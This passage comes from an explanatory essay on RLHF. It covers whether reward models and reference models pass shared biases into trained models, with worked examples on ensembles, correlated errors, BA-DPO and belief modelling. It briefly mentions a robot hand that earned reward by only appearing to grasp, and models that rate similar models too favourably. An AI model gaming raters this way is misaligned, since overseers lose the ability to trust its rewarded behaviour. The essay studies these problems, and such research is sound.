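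Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error that varies from answer to answer. Adding any amount h(y) to the value of each answer y and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Scores that favour lists could therefore come from reward models that correctly reflect a human liking for lists, or from models that all overrate lists. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

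That evidence has to be better than another model's scores. If a developer treats a stronger model's scores as the truth, any independent error in them looks like an error that all the ensemble's members share. If the stronger model has the same bias as the ensemble, the measurement won't detect that bias. Both 2023 experiments used larger models as evaluators, so they are especially vulnerable to the second problem.

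Using disagreement to choose new comparisons has not always worked either. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that asking raters about the answers an ensemble disagreed on worked no better than choosing answers at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. An ensemble built from different model families might do better, but it would still direct raters away from errors that all its members share.

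### Several reference models

Suppose a developer penalises departure from K reference models at once, giving each a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to one. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derived the exact solution. The sum of the penalties is

Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = Σ_y π(y) [log π(y) − Σ α_i log π_i(y)]

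The last term is the logarithm of a product, π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K. This product is the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities. Apart from a constant, the summed penalty is therefore an ordinary KL penalty whose reference is that geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. The trained model is

π\*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K × exp(r(y)/β)

If any one model gives an answer a probability of zero, the product is zero, and no reward can raise it. A mixture, the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities, keeps every answer that at least one model gives. Aminian and colleagues show that a mixture serves as the reference if the penalty measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. A developer could also use a mixture as the reference in the usual penalty.

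The table extends the four-answer example with a second reference model that gives answer D 40 percent of the time. The two models have equal weights, β is 1, and the penalty is the usual one.

| Answer | First model | Second model | After training, geometric mean | After training, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
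| D | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.64 |

The average score is 1.36 with the geometric mean and 2.41 with the mixture. In the geometric mean, a tiny probability has almost the same effect as a zero. If the first model gave D one time in a million, the probability of D before training would be about 0.001 with the geometric mean and 0.20 with the mixture.

The geometric mean works better when the unusual answer is a bad one. If one model gives a nonsensical answer a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the geometric mean is one in a billion, but the mixture is one in two million. A developer has reason to prefer the geometric mean if their main worry is one model's odd habits, or the mixture if it is missing good answers.

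This choice can also affect which answers raters see, because Aminian and colleagues' algorithms draw the compared answers from the combined reference model. Raters would never judge D with the geometric mean, whereas D would make up 20 percent of the compared answers with the mixture.

Neither method corrects a bias that the reference models share. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer coffee to tea. If one reference model recommends coffee 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, both methods of combining them give an even split, and training at β = 1 then matches people's preferences exactly. If the two models recommend coffee 20 and 40 percent of the time, the trained model recommends it only about half the time under either method. The biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions, and a developer can't tell whether they do without knowing what people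 prefer.

### Several models writing the answers

Adding models widens the range of responses being compared only if the models produce different kinds of responses, and the 21 models in the PRISM experiment tended to leave out the same kinds.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. The researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared these lists to score the similarity of two answers, with 1 meaning identical. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. The researchers warn that an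 ensemble may not provide real diversity if its members share training data and alignment methods.

The comparison with unrelated requests makes the models' answers look more alike than they are, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some words. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so two models with an average similarity of 0.71 could be giving different ideas much of the time.

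Some of the effect remained. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers from one model passed that mark two to three times as often. The critique doesn't settle whether models' answers are less varied than people's, because neither study has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

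Their analysis of metaphors about time illustrates what several writers would contribute. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors each. About 80 percent of the 750 responses compared time to a river, as did 85 percent of those that offered just one metaphor. At the 85 percent rate, four responses drawn at random would all be about rivers roughly half the time. People also often compare time to a river, so the repetition may partly reflect human habits, but raters who see four river metaphors still can't show that they prefer something else.

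The remaining responses compared time to many other things, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, so these models could give unusual answers without retraining. Across 12 topics, the strongest rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers were good.

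Using several models to write the responses also varies the wording that raters see, so a developer can check whether a preference depends on one model's style. It does not remove typicality bias, which is the raters' own tendency to prefer familiar text.

### Whether agreement can stand in for truth

An answer can be wrong even when several models agree on it. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method published in 1979, estimates how accurate judges are from their agreement alone. It assumes that every question has a true answer, that each judge has fixed error rates, and that, given the true answer, the judges' errors are independent of one another.

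In the simplest case, two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate judges with independent errors agree 68 percent of the time, each could be right either 80 or 20 percent of the time, because reversing every answer leaves the agreement unchanged. Adding more judges doesn't resolve this, so the method has to assume that judges usually do better than chance. With three or more judges, it can also estimate each one's accuracy separately.

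The larger problem is the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that out of 100 questions, two judges are both right on 65 and both wrong on 25, and each alone is right on 5. They agree on 90 questions, although each is right on only 70. Someone who assumed independent errors would calculate from this agreement that each judge was about 95 percent accurate, and would conclude that an answer both gave was almost certainly correct, when it is correct 72 percent of the time.

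Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often both models picked the same wrong option, among the questions both had answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
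|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. The baseline may be too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who misunderstood a question might also choose the same wrong option, so not all of the excess comes from how developers build models.

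Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to a preference judgement. They measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If the errors of ten reward models were that strongly correlated, the ten would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. But any mistake in a human rating counts as an error by every model, so 0.65 probably overstates the correlation between the models' own errors.

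Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, each compared only with models from other developers, this excess agreement rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones, so post-training may be making models more alike.

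Models also tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers from other models were correct, without seeing the right answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a much larger Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. Across all the judges, similarity to the judge correlated with higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

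Both studies mostly used exam questions, which have correct answers, so they don't measure whether models share errors about what people value. Dawid–Skene is also harder to apply to values because it assumes a single true answer, and people differ on "Freedom" versus "Love". If most reward models in an ensemble had the same leaning, the method would treat that leaning as the truth and rate the model that departed from it as less accurate.

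Differences between models are still useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the larger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A developer could therefore choose ensemble members by how little their errors overlap, rather than by company or model name. An answer key makes it possible to measure that overlap on exam questions, but for reward models the developer would first need to know what people prefer on the questions where the models might be wrong.

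## What ground truth would separate values from model bias

To measure a reward model's errors, a developer needs an independent record of what people value. Raters' choices are an imperfect record because each choice depends on both the rater's values and how the rater turns those values into a decision.

### Why choices alone do not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could separate the two by watching what people do. They describe a person with three objects:

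- The policy, π, is what the person does in each situation.
- The reward, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants.
- The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy. It contains all of the person's reasoning, including mistakes and biases.

A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the behaviour π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the machine already knows π perfectly, so watching more behaviour would teach it nothing. In RLHF, this would mean knowing which answer each rater would choose from every possible pair.

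Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is to pick a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observation therefore rules out no reward at all. Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers:

| Planner | Reward | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 for the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | The rater likes long answers |
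| Indifferent: picks the longer answer whatever the reward | 0 for both | The rater wants nothing and picks out of habit |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 for the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | The rater dislikes long answers and always picks what they like least |
| Fallible: picks what seems most accurate, judging by length | 1 for an accurate answer, 0 for an inaccurate one | The rater wants accuracy and mistakes length for it |

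The paper constructs the rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs for any behaviour. The fallible pair is the kind of explanation a person might give. All four pairs predict the same choices, but a machine trying to serve this rater should write long answers if the rater is rational, short ones if anti-rational, and accurate ones if fallible.

A wrong guess can lead to high regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

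Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs, even though most people would dismiss the anti-rational one as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward reproduces the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs take only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so all of them are close to the minimum complexity.

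A realistic explanation needs much more detail. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of one person's planner would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

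The paper proves that the odd pairs have close to the minimum complexity in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Its claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative evidence. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational.

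Ruling out the odd explanations requires what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. RLHF also relies on one, since the Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' choices follow their values apart from random noise. A consistent liking for long answers therefore counts as something raters value. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of assumption too strong, because people's errors are often systematic.

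### What swapping models can identify

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss language models as a source of bias, but their result suggests a contrast between raters and models. A developer can't remove a rater's tendency to anchor and ask the same person to choose again. Giving raters more time or hiding an author's name can reduce some biases, but most of a person's planner stays the same. A language model is much easier to replace. If a developer replaces the model, keeps the same raters, instructions and prompts, and sees the result change by more than chance, the developer can conclude that the model caused the change without knowing what the raters value.

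The swap can't detect what the models have in common. In the formula for ensembles, a model's score is the answer's value v plus a shared error b and the model's own error e_i, so the difference between two models' scores is

r₁(y) − r₂(y) = e₁(y) − e₂(y)

The comparison needs no ground truth because the value v cancels. The shared error b also cancels, so swapping Llama for Gemma can reveal that one scores "Freedom" higher, but not that both overrate lists.

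### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment tests every combination of several factors. Suppose a developer has two language models and two groups of raters. The developer varies which model writes the compared answers, which one the reward model is built from, which one serves as the reference model, and which group does the rating. This design produces 16 finished models but needs only four sets of human comparisons, because only the model that writes the answers and the rater group affect what raters see and choose. Each set can train two reward models, and each reward model can train two finished models.

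People also write answers to the same prompts, as a reference point. Raters compare these with the finished models' answers, and every reward model scores them.

| What changes | What a difference in results identifies | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| The model that writes the compared answers | The effect of the comparison set | Which answers raters saw, how often they saw them, and how the wording affected them |
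| The reward model's base | Tendencies the reward model inherits | The base's pretraining and its developer's later training |
| The reference model | What the final training preserves | The KL penalty and the starting weights |
| The rater group | Differences between groups of people | The groups' values and their biases |
| Human-written answers instead of model-written ones | Some tendencies that both models share | The content and the style of human writing |

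Extra runs could separate some of these effects. If one model rewrites the other's answers without changing their content, any change in raters' choices comes from the wording. If the developer turns off the KL penalty, any remaining difference between the two reference models' results comes from their starting weights. But swapping models cannot separate a rater group's values from its biases.

Crossing the factors can also show how they interact, which varying only the base model can't do. Suppose the Llama and Gemma reward models differ by 0.6 points on some question when Llama wrote the compared answers, and by 0.2 points when Gemma did. The reward model's base would then matter less with Gemma's answers. The developer would have to repeat each run with several random seeds to tell whether a gap of that size could be chance.

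The human-written answers can expose some errors that the models share. If raters prefer a religious reply to someone grieving, but all eight reward models score it below the secular replies, the models share an error. This test only covers answers somebody thought to write. It also assumes that the raters' preference reflects what they value, which the experiment can't establish.

### Simulated raters

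One way around this is to simulate raters whose values are known. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward, so they could see when further training began to lower that reward. Coste and colleagues later adopted this design to test ensembles of reward models.

With simulated raters, a developer could run all 16 combinations cheaply and measure exactly how far each result is from the true reward. This would test whether RLHF can recover a known reward, but it would not establish what people value. A simulated rater doesn't get tired or trust a confident tone unless someone programs it to. If the rater is a fine-tuned language model, it may also share tendencies with the models being tested and make them look more accurate than they are.

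### Planted biases

Another option is to plant a known bias in otherwise realistic data. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) took prompts and answer pairs from UltraFeedback and added a signature to each answer. The first names in the signatures came from lists that researchers use to test for discrimination, and each name signalled a gender and a race.

Sixty simulated raters voted on the answers, with four raters for each pair. Each rater had a personal bias for or against women's names and Black-coded names. On average, they favoured each by about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so an average rater would choose the favoured name about 73 percent of the time if the two answers were otherwise equal. The reference model used each group of names about equally often.

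Bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, adds a term for each rater's bias:

P(rater k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θ_k · (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute the developer declared, such as a woman's name, and 0 otherwise. θ_k is how much rater k favours that attribute. Training estimates θ_k and the language model's weights together. When a rater who favours the attribute prefers the answer that has it, the method attributes part of that preference to bias, so the language model learns less from it.

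| Model | Training | Signs with a woman's name | Signs with a Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Before preference training | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| | DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| | BA-DPO | 54.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Before preference training | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| | DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| | BA-DPO | 49.2% | 55.5% |

The BA-DPO rows use a simple version with one θ for all raters. This version removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO caused, without lowering answer quality as scored by a separate reward model.

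DPO magnified the raters' bias. An average rater favoured women's names by odds of about 2.7 to 1, while training raised Qwen's odds of using a woman's name about 27-fold. This fits DPO's exact solution, in which a small β turns a moderate bias into near certainty.

Because the researchers had planted the biases, they could check the method's estimates against the true values. With a separate θ for each rater, the estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with those values. The single θ for Black-coded names was too low, at 0.62 to 0.68, when the raters' true average bias was 1.13. One class of 20 raters leaned against these names, so some votes cancelled out.

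Real votes cannot provide such a check. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link all the raters, their votes determine how much the raters' biases differ but not the average bias. Suppose three raters have biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points towards long answers, and length has no value. They would vote the same way if length were worth one point and their biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a bias that all raters share affects their votes in the same way as a value.

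Someone therefore has to choose the average. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the reference model's answers. A developer can instead set a target, such as an even split. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a normative decision that the votes cannot determine.

With this default, the method also removes the raters' shared influence on an attribute by keeping the model's own habit. This looked fair in the experiment because the reference model was balanced by design. If that model had signed 80 percent of its answers with men's names, the default would have preserved the bias.

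The researchers also ran a test with about 31,000 judgements by 227 real raters, declaring length as the attribute. DPO made Qwen's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so we can't tell from this result whether half was the right amount to remove.

The researchers also measured how well each trained model predicted raters' choices. DPO's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher on pairs that differed greatly in length than on other pairs, and BA-DPO cut this gap to 2 points or less. The smaller gap is evidence that the model relied less on length, but it doesn't show that the raters were wrong to prefer longer answers.

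The same design could test for model bias. A developer could train a model to sign 80 percent of its answers with men's names, then use it in turn as the writer, the reward model's base and the reference model. If the simulated raters didn't care about names, any of the habit that remained would have come from the model. But this would only test for habits that someone thought to plant. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, biases that nobody had declared stayed in the trained model.

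### Human evidence without model text

Surveys, everyday choices and group deliberation can all take place before anyone reads a model's answers. If a representative survey finds that 70 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, a developer can compare that figure, which no model's writing has affected, with how often each of the 16 finished models recommends coffee.

Evidence from surveys, everyday choices and group deliberation has its own biases. Coyne points out that small changes in a question's wording can substantially change the answers. The order of questions can also change how people describe their values. Everyday choices depend on prices and habits as well as on values. Deliberation gives people time to correct mistakes, but a few persuasive members can sway the group.

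General statements about values are also hard to turn into judgements about particular texts. Someone who says that honesty matters more than kindness hasn't said which of two replies about a friend's bad cake is better. In Collective Constitutional AI, a method that Coyne discusses, a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them to answers. The group can choose without seeing model text, but the model's tendencies may still affect how it interprets the principles. A developer could measure this by having a different model apply the same principles.

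Human data without model-generated text is also becoming harder to collect, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they looked for human answers to compare with models' answers.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Some questions, such as whether a program works or a dose is safe, have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Experiments on these questions can show that raters approve of false answers. But such experiments test accuracy more than values. A training method could recover the correct answers from misled raters and still misjudge how people weigh freedom against love.

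Checkable tasks could still help estimate the average bias, which votes leave undetermined. Suppose raters who want only a correct answer compare pairs of equally correct answers and choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. Their length bias is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A developer could subtract 0.4 points from the value of length when the same raters judge matters of opinion, if the bias is equally strong there. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the average from a few raters known to be unbiased, though someone would still have to decide who those raters are.

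### Modelling what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what raters believe about the behaviour they judge. In the robot-hand example, a system with a model of what the raters believed they saw could reward actual grasping.

Their theory assumes that people value behaviour for a finite list of features. Let λ be the list of how strongly each feature is really present, ε the list of how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R the list of how much the rater values each feature. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

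true value = λ · R and feedback = ε · R

Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, and a rater values them at 2 and 1. A clear but wrong answer has features (0, 1), so its true value is 1. If the rater believes it is accurate, they score it as (1, 1), giving it 3. The same rater gives 1 to another answer, which they recognise as clear but wrong. A researcher who knows what the rater believed in both cases can tell from the second score that clarity is worth 1, and from the difference between the scores that accuracy is worth 2. The misleading answer's true value must then be 1.

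This fails if the rater thinks every clear answer is accurate and every unclear one inaccurate. The rater's beliefs are then always (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the feedback shows only that accuracy and clarity are worth 3 together. The value of clarity alone, and so of a clear but wrong answer, could be anything, however much feedback of this kind we collect.

Lang and Forré's result recovers the true value of every behaviour under these conditions:

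- The researcher knows the features, how strongly each is present in every possible behaviour, and what the rater believes about them after every observation.
- The rater's feedback gives each feature the same weight as the rater's values do.
- The researcher knows the rater's feedback on every observation. The main theory treats this feedback as a number, and an appendix covers choices between observations in a special case.
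- The belief model is complete, meaning that any two sets of weights that predict the same feedback also give every behaviour the same value.

A belief model is complete if the real features of every behaviour equal a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believes after some observations. In the example where the rater recognises one wrong answer, (0, 1) is one of those lists. When the rater always confuses clarity with accuracy, the model is incomplete because no multiple of (1, 1) equals (0, 1).

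Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's features and beliefs exactly. They therefore define a looser kind of model, which covers the true one if it can represent all the values and feedback the true model allows. They tentatively propose building such models from foundation models, large general-purpose networks that include language models. A language model's tendencies could then enter through its account of what raters believe.

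Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a belief model, because a belief model is an assumption about the planner. Lang and Forré describe a trivial belief model whose only feature is "goodness". It fits any feedback, but anyone who could specify it would already know what the rater values. Their approach is useful only if beliefs are easier to discover than values. That seems plausible for a robot hand filmed from one angle, because a second camera shows what the rater missed. For a long legal argument, a reader's beliefs about each step could be as hard to discover as their values.

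### What should count as the truth about values

People may say one thing in a survey, choose another when they rate answers, and reach a third view after discussion. Researchers differ on which of these should be the ground truth.

One view is that people are by definition the source of human values. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action doesn't fit human values, however highly a model scores it. People who hold this view accept that individual judgements can be wrong, and suggest improving them with deliberation, expert advice or AI assistance.

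Even if a model could replace a committee by accurately predicting its decisions, people would still have to make some of those decisions themselves to show that the predictions were accurate. On this view, a model can make many of the judgements, but its own predictions can't be the evidence that it has learned people's values.

Another standard is what people would judge after learning more and thinking longer. This would exclude mistakes such as approving a wrong answer because it sounded confident. Nobody can observe the judgments people would eventually reach this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers' attempts to specify the process remain disputed.

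A partial test is still possible. One group of raters could start from one model's answers and a second group from another model's. Both groups could then question experts, read opposing arguments and revise their verdicts. If the groups still disagreed more than chance would explain, reflection would not have removed the influence of the model they started from.

Althaus objects in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism may survive reflection. Some fanatics might see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. This is a reason to doubt whether AI should adopt everyone's reflective values. But those values would still be human, so the objection has little bearing on whether RLHF learns human values or a model's.

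According to Coyne, the standard depends on what raters are judging. The table lists some of Coyne's examples and recommendations. Coyne does not discuss swapping models, so the last column extends the scheme to model bias.

| Question for raters | What their verdicts should do | A sign of model bias |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Provide evidence about a fact | Raters approve a wrong dose only when a particular model words it |
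| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Provide evidence about the community's standards | The result moves away from a representative survey when the writer changes |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's own judgement | The finished model departs from the developer's own choices when the base model changes |
| Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | Settle the matter with a representative group's authority | The group's decision changes when another model writes the options |

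Swapping models is especially useful when raters have the authority to settle a question, because it can show whether the group's decision depended on which model wrote the options.

Different purposes also need different quality checks. OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time, which suited a project that aimed to follow those researchers' preferences. The same rule would spoil a survey of community standards, because it would remove people whose views the survey should record.

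Vague instructions are also a problem. Coyne notes that raters who are asked if answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. If different raters apply different standards, no single ground truth fits all of their judgments.

Some people think biased human values may be good enough. They argue that an AI that followed people's stated preferences, mistakes included, would probably avoid the worst outcomes and give people time to work out better values. This is more plausible if training keeps small biases small, but DPO turned a 73 percent preference for certain names into near certainty. The argument also assumes that the biases come from people. If most people prefer coffee but the finished model recommends tea because its reference model did, it doesn't reflect even people's biased preferences.

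### Combining actions with approval

People often do things they don't approve of. One proposal for separating their values from their biases is to collect evidence of both what they do and what they approve of. The assumption is that the same preferences and beliefs lie behind both, so any difference between them comes from bias. For example, people tend to favour immediate rewards more in what they do than in what they say they want.

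Suppose an option's value to a person is v, their actions reveal v + b_act, and their approval reveals v + b_app, where the b terms are biases. Subtracting one signal from the other cancels the value and leaves b_act − b_app, just as the value cancels when a developer swaps models. A nonzero difference means that at least one signal is biased, but it doesn't identify which one. Someone who approves of eating fruit but keeps buying cake may lack self-control, or they may prefer cake and say what sounds responsible.

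Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the combined evidence, because approving of something is also an action. Choosing between explanations requires an assumption, such as that approval is the better guide when a choice has long-term effects. The proposal would still need labelled examples of biases, though hopefully fewer. A sensible first step would be to train one model on people's actions and another on their approval, and see whether the models behave differently.

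Comparing actions with approval also misses biases that affect both equally. If a persuasive answer convinces a reader that a bad investment is safe, the reader may approve of the answer and buy the investment too. A researcher could detect a model's influence by randomly assigning people to get travel advice from one of two models. If the groups rate the advice differently but book similar trips, the choice of model has affected their approval more than their plans. If they also book different trips, the choice of model has changed what they do. The researcher would need a third group that gets no advice to find out what people would have booked without either model.
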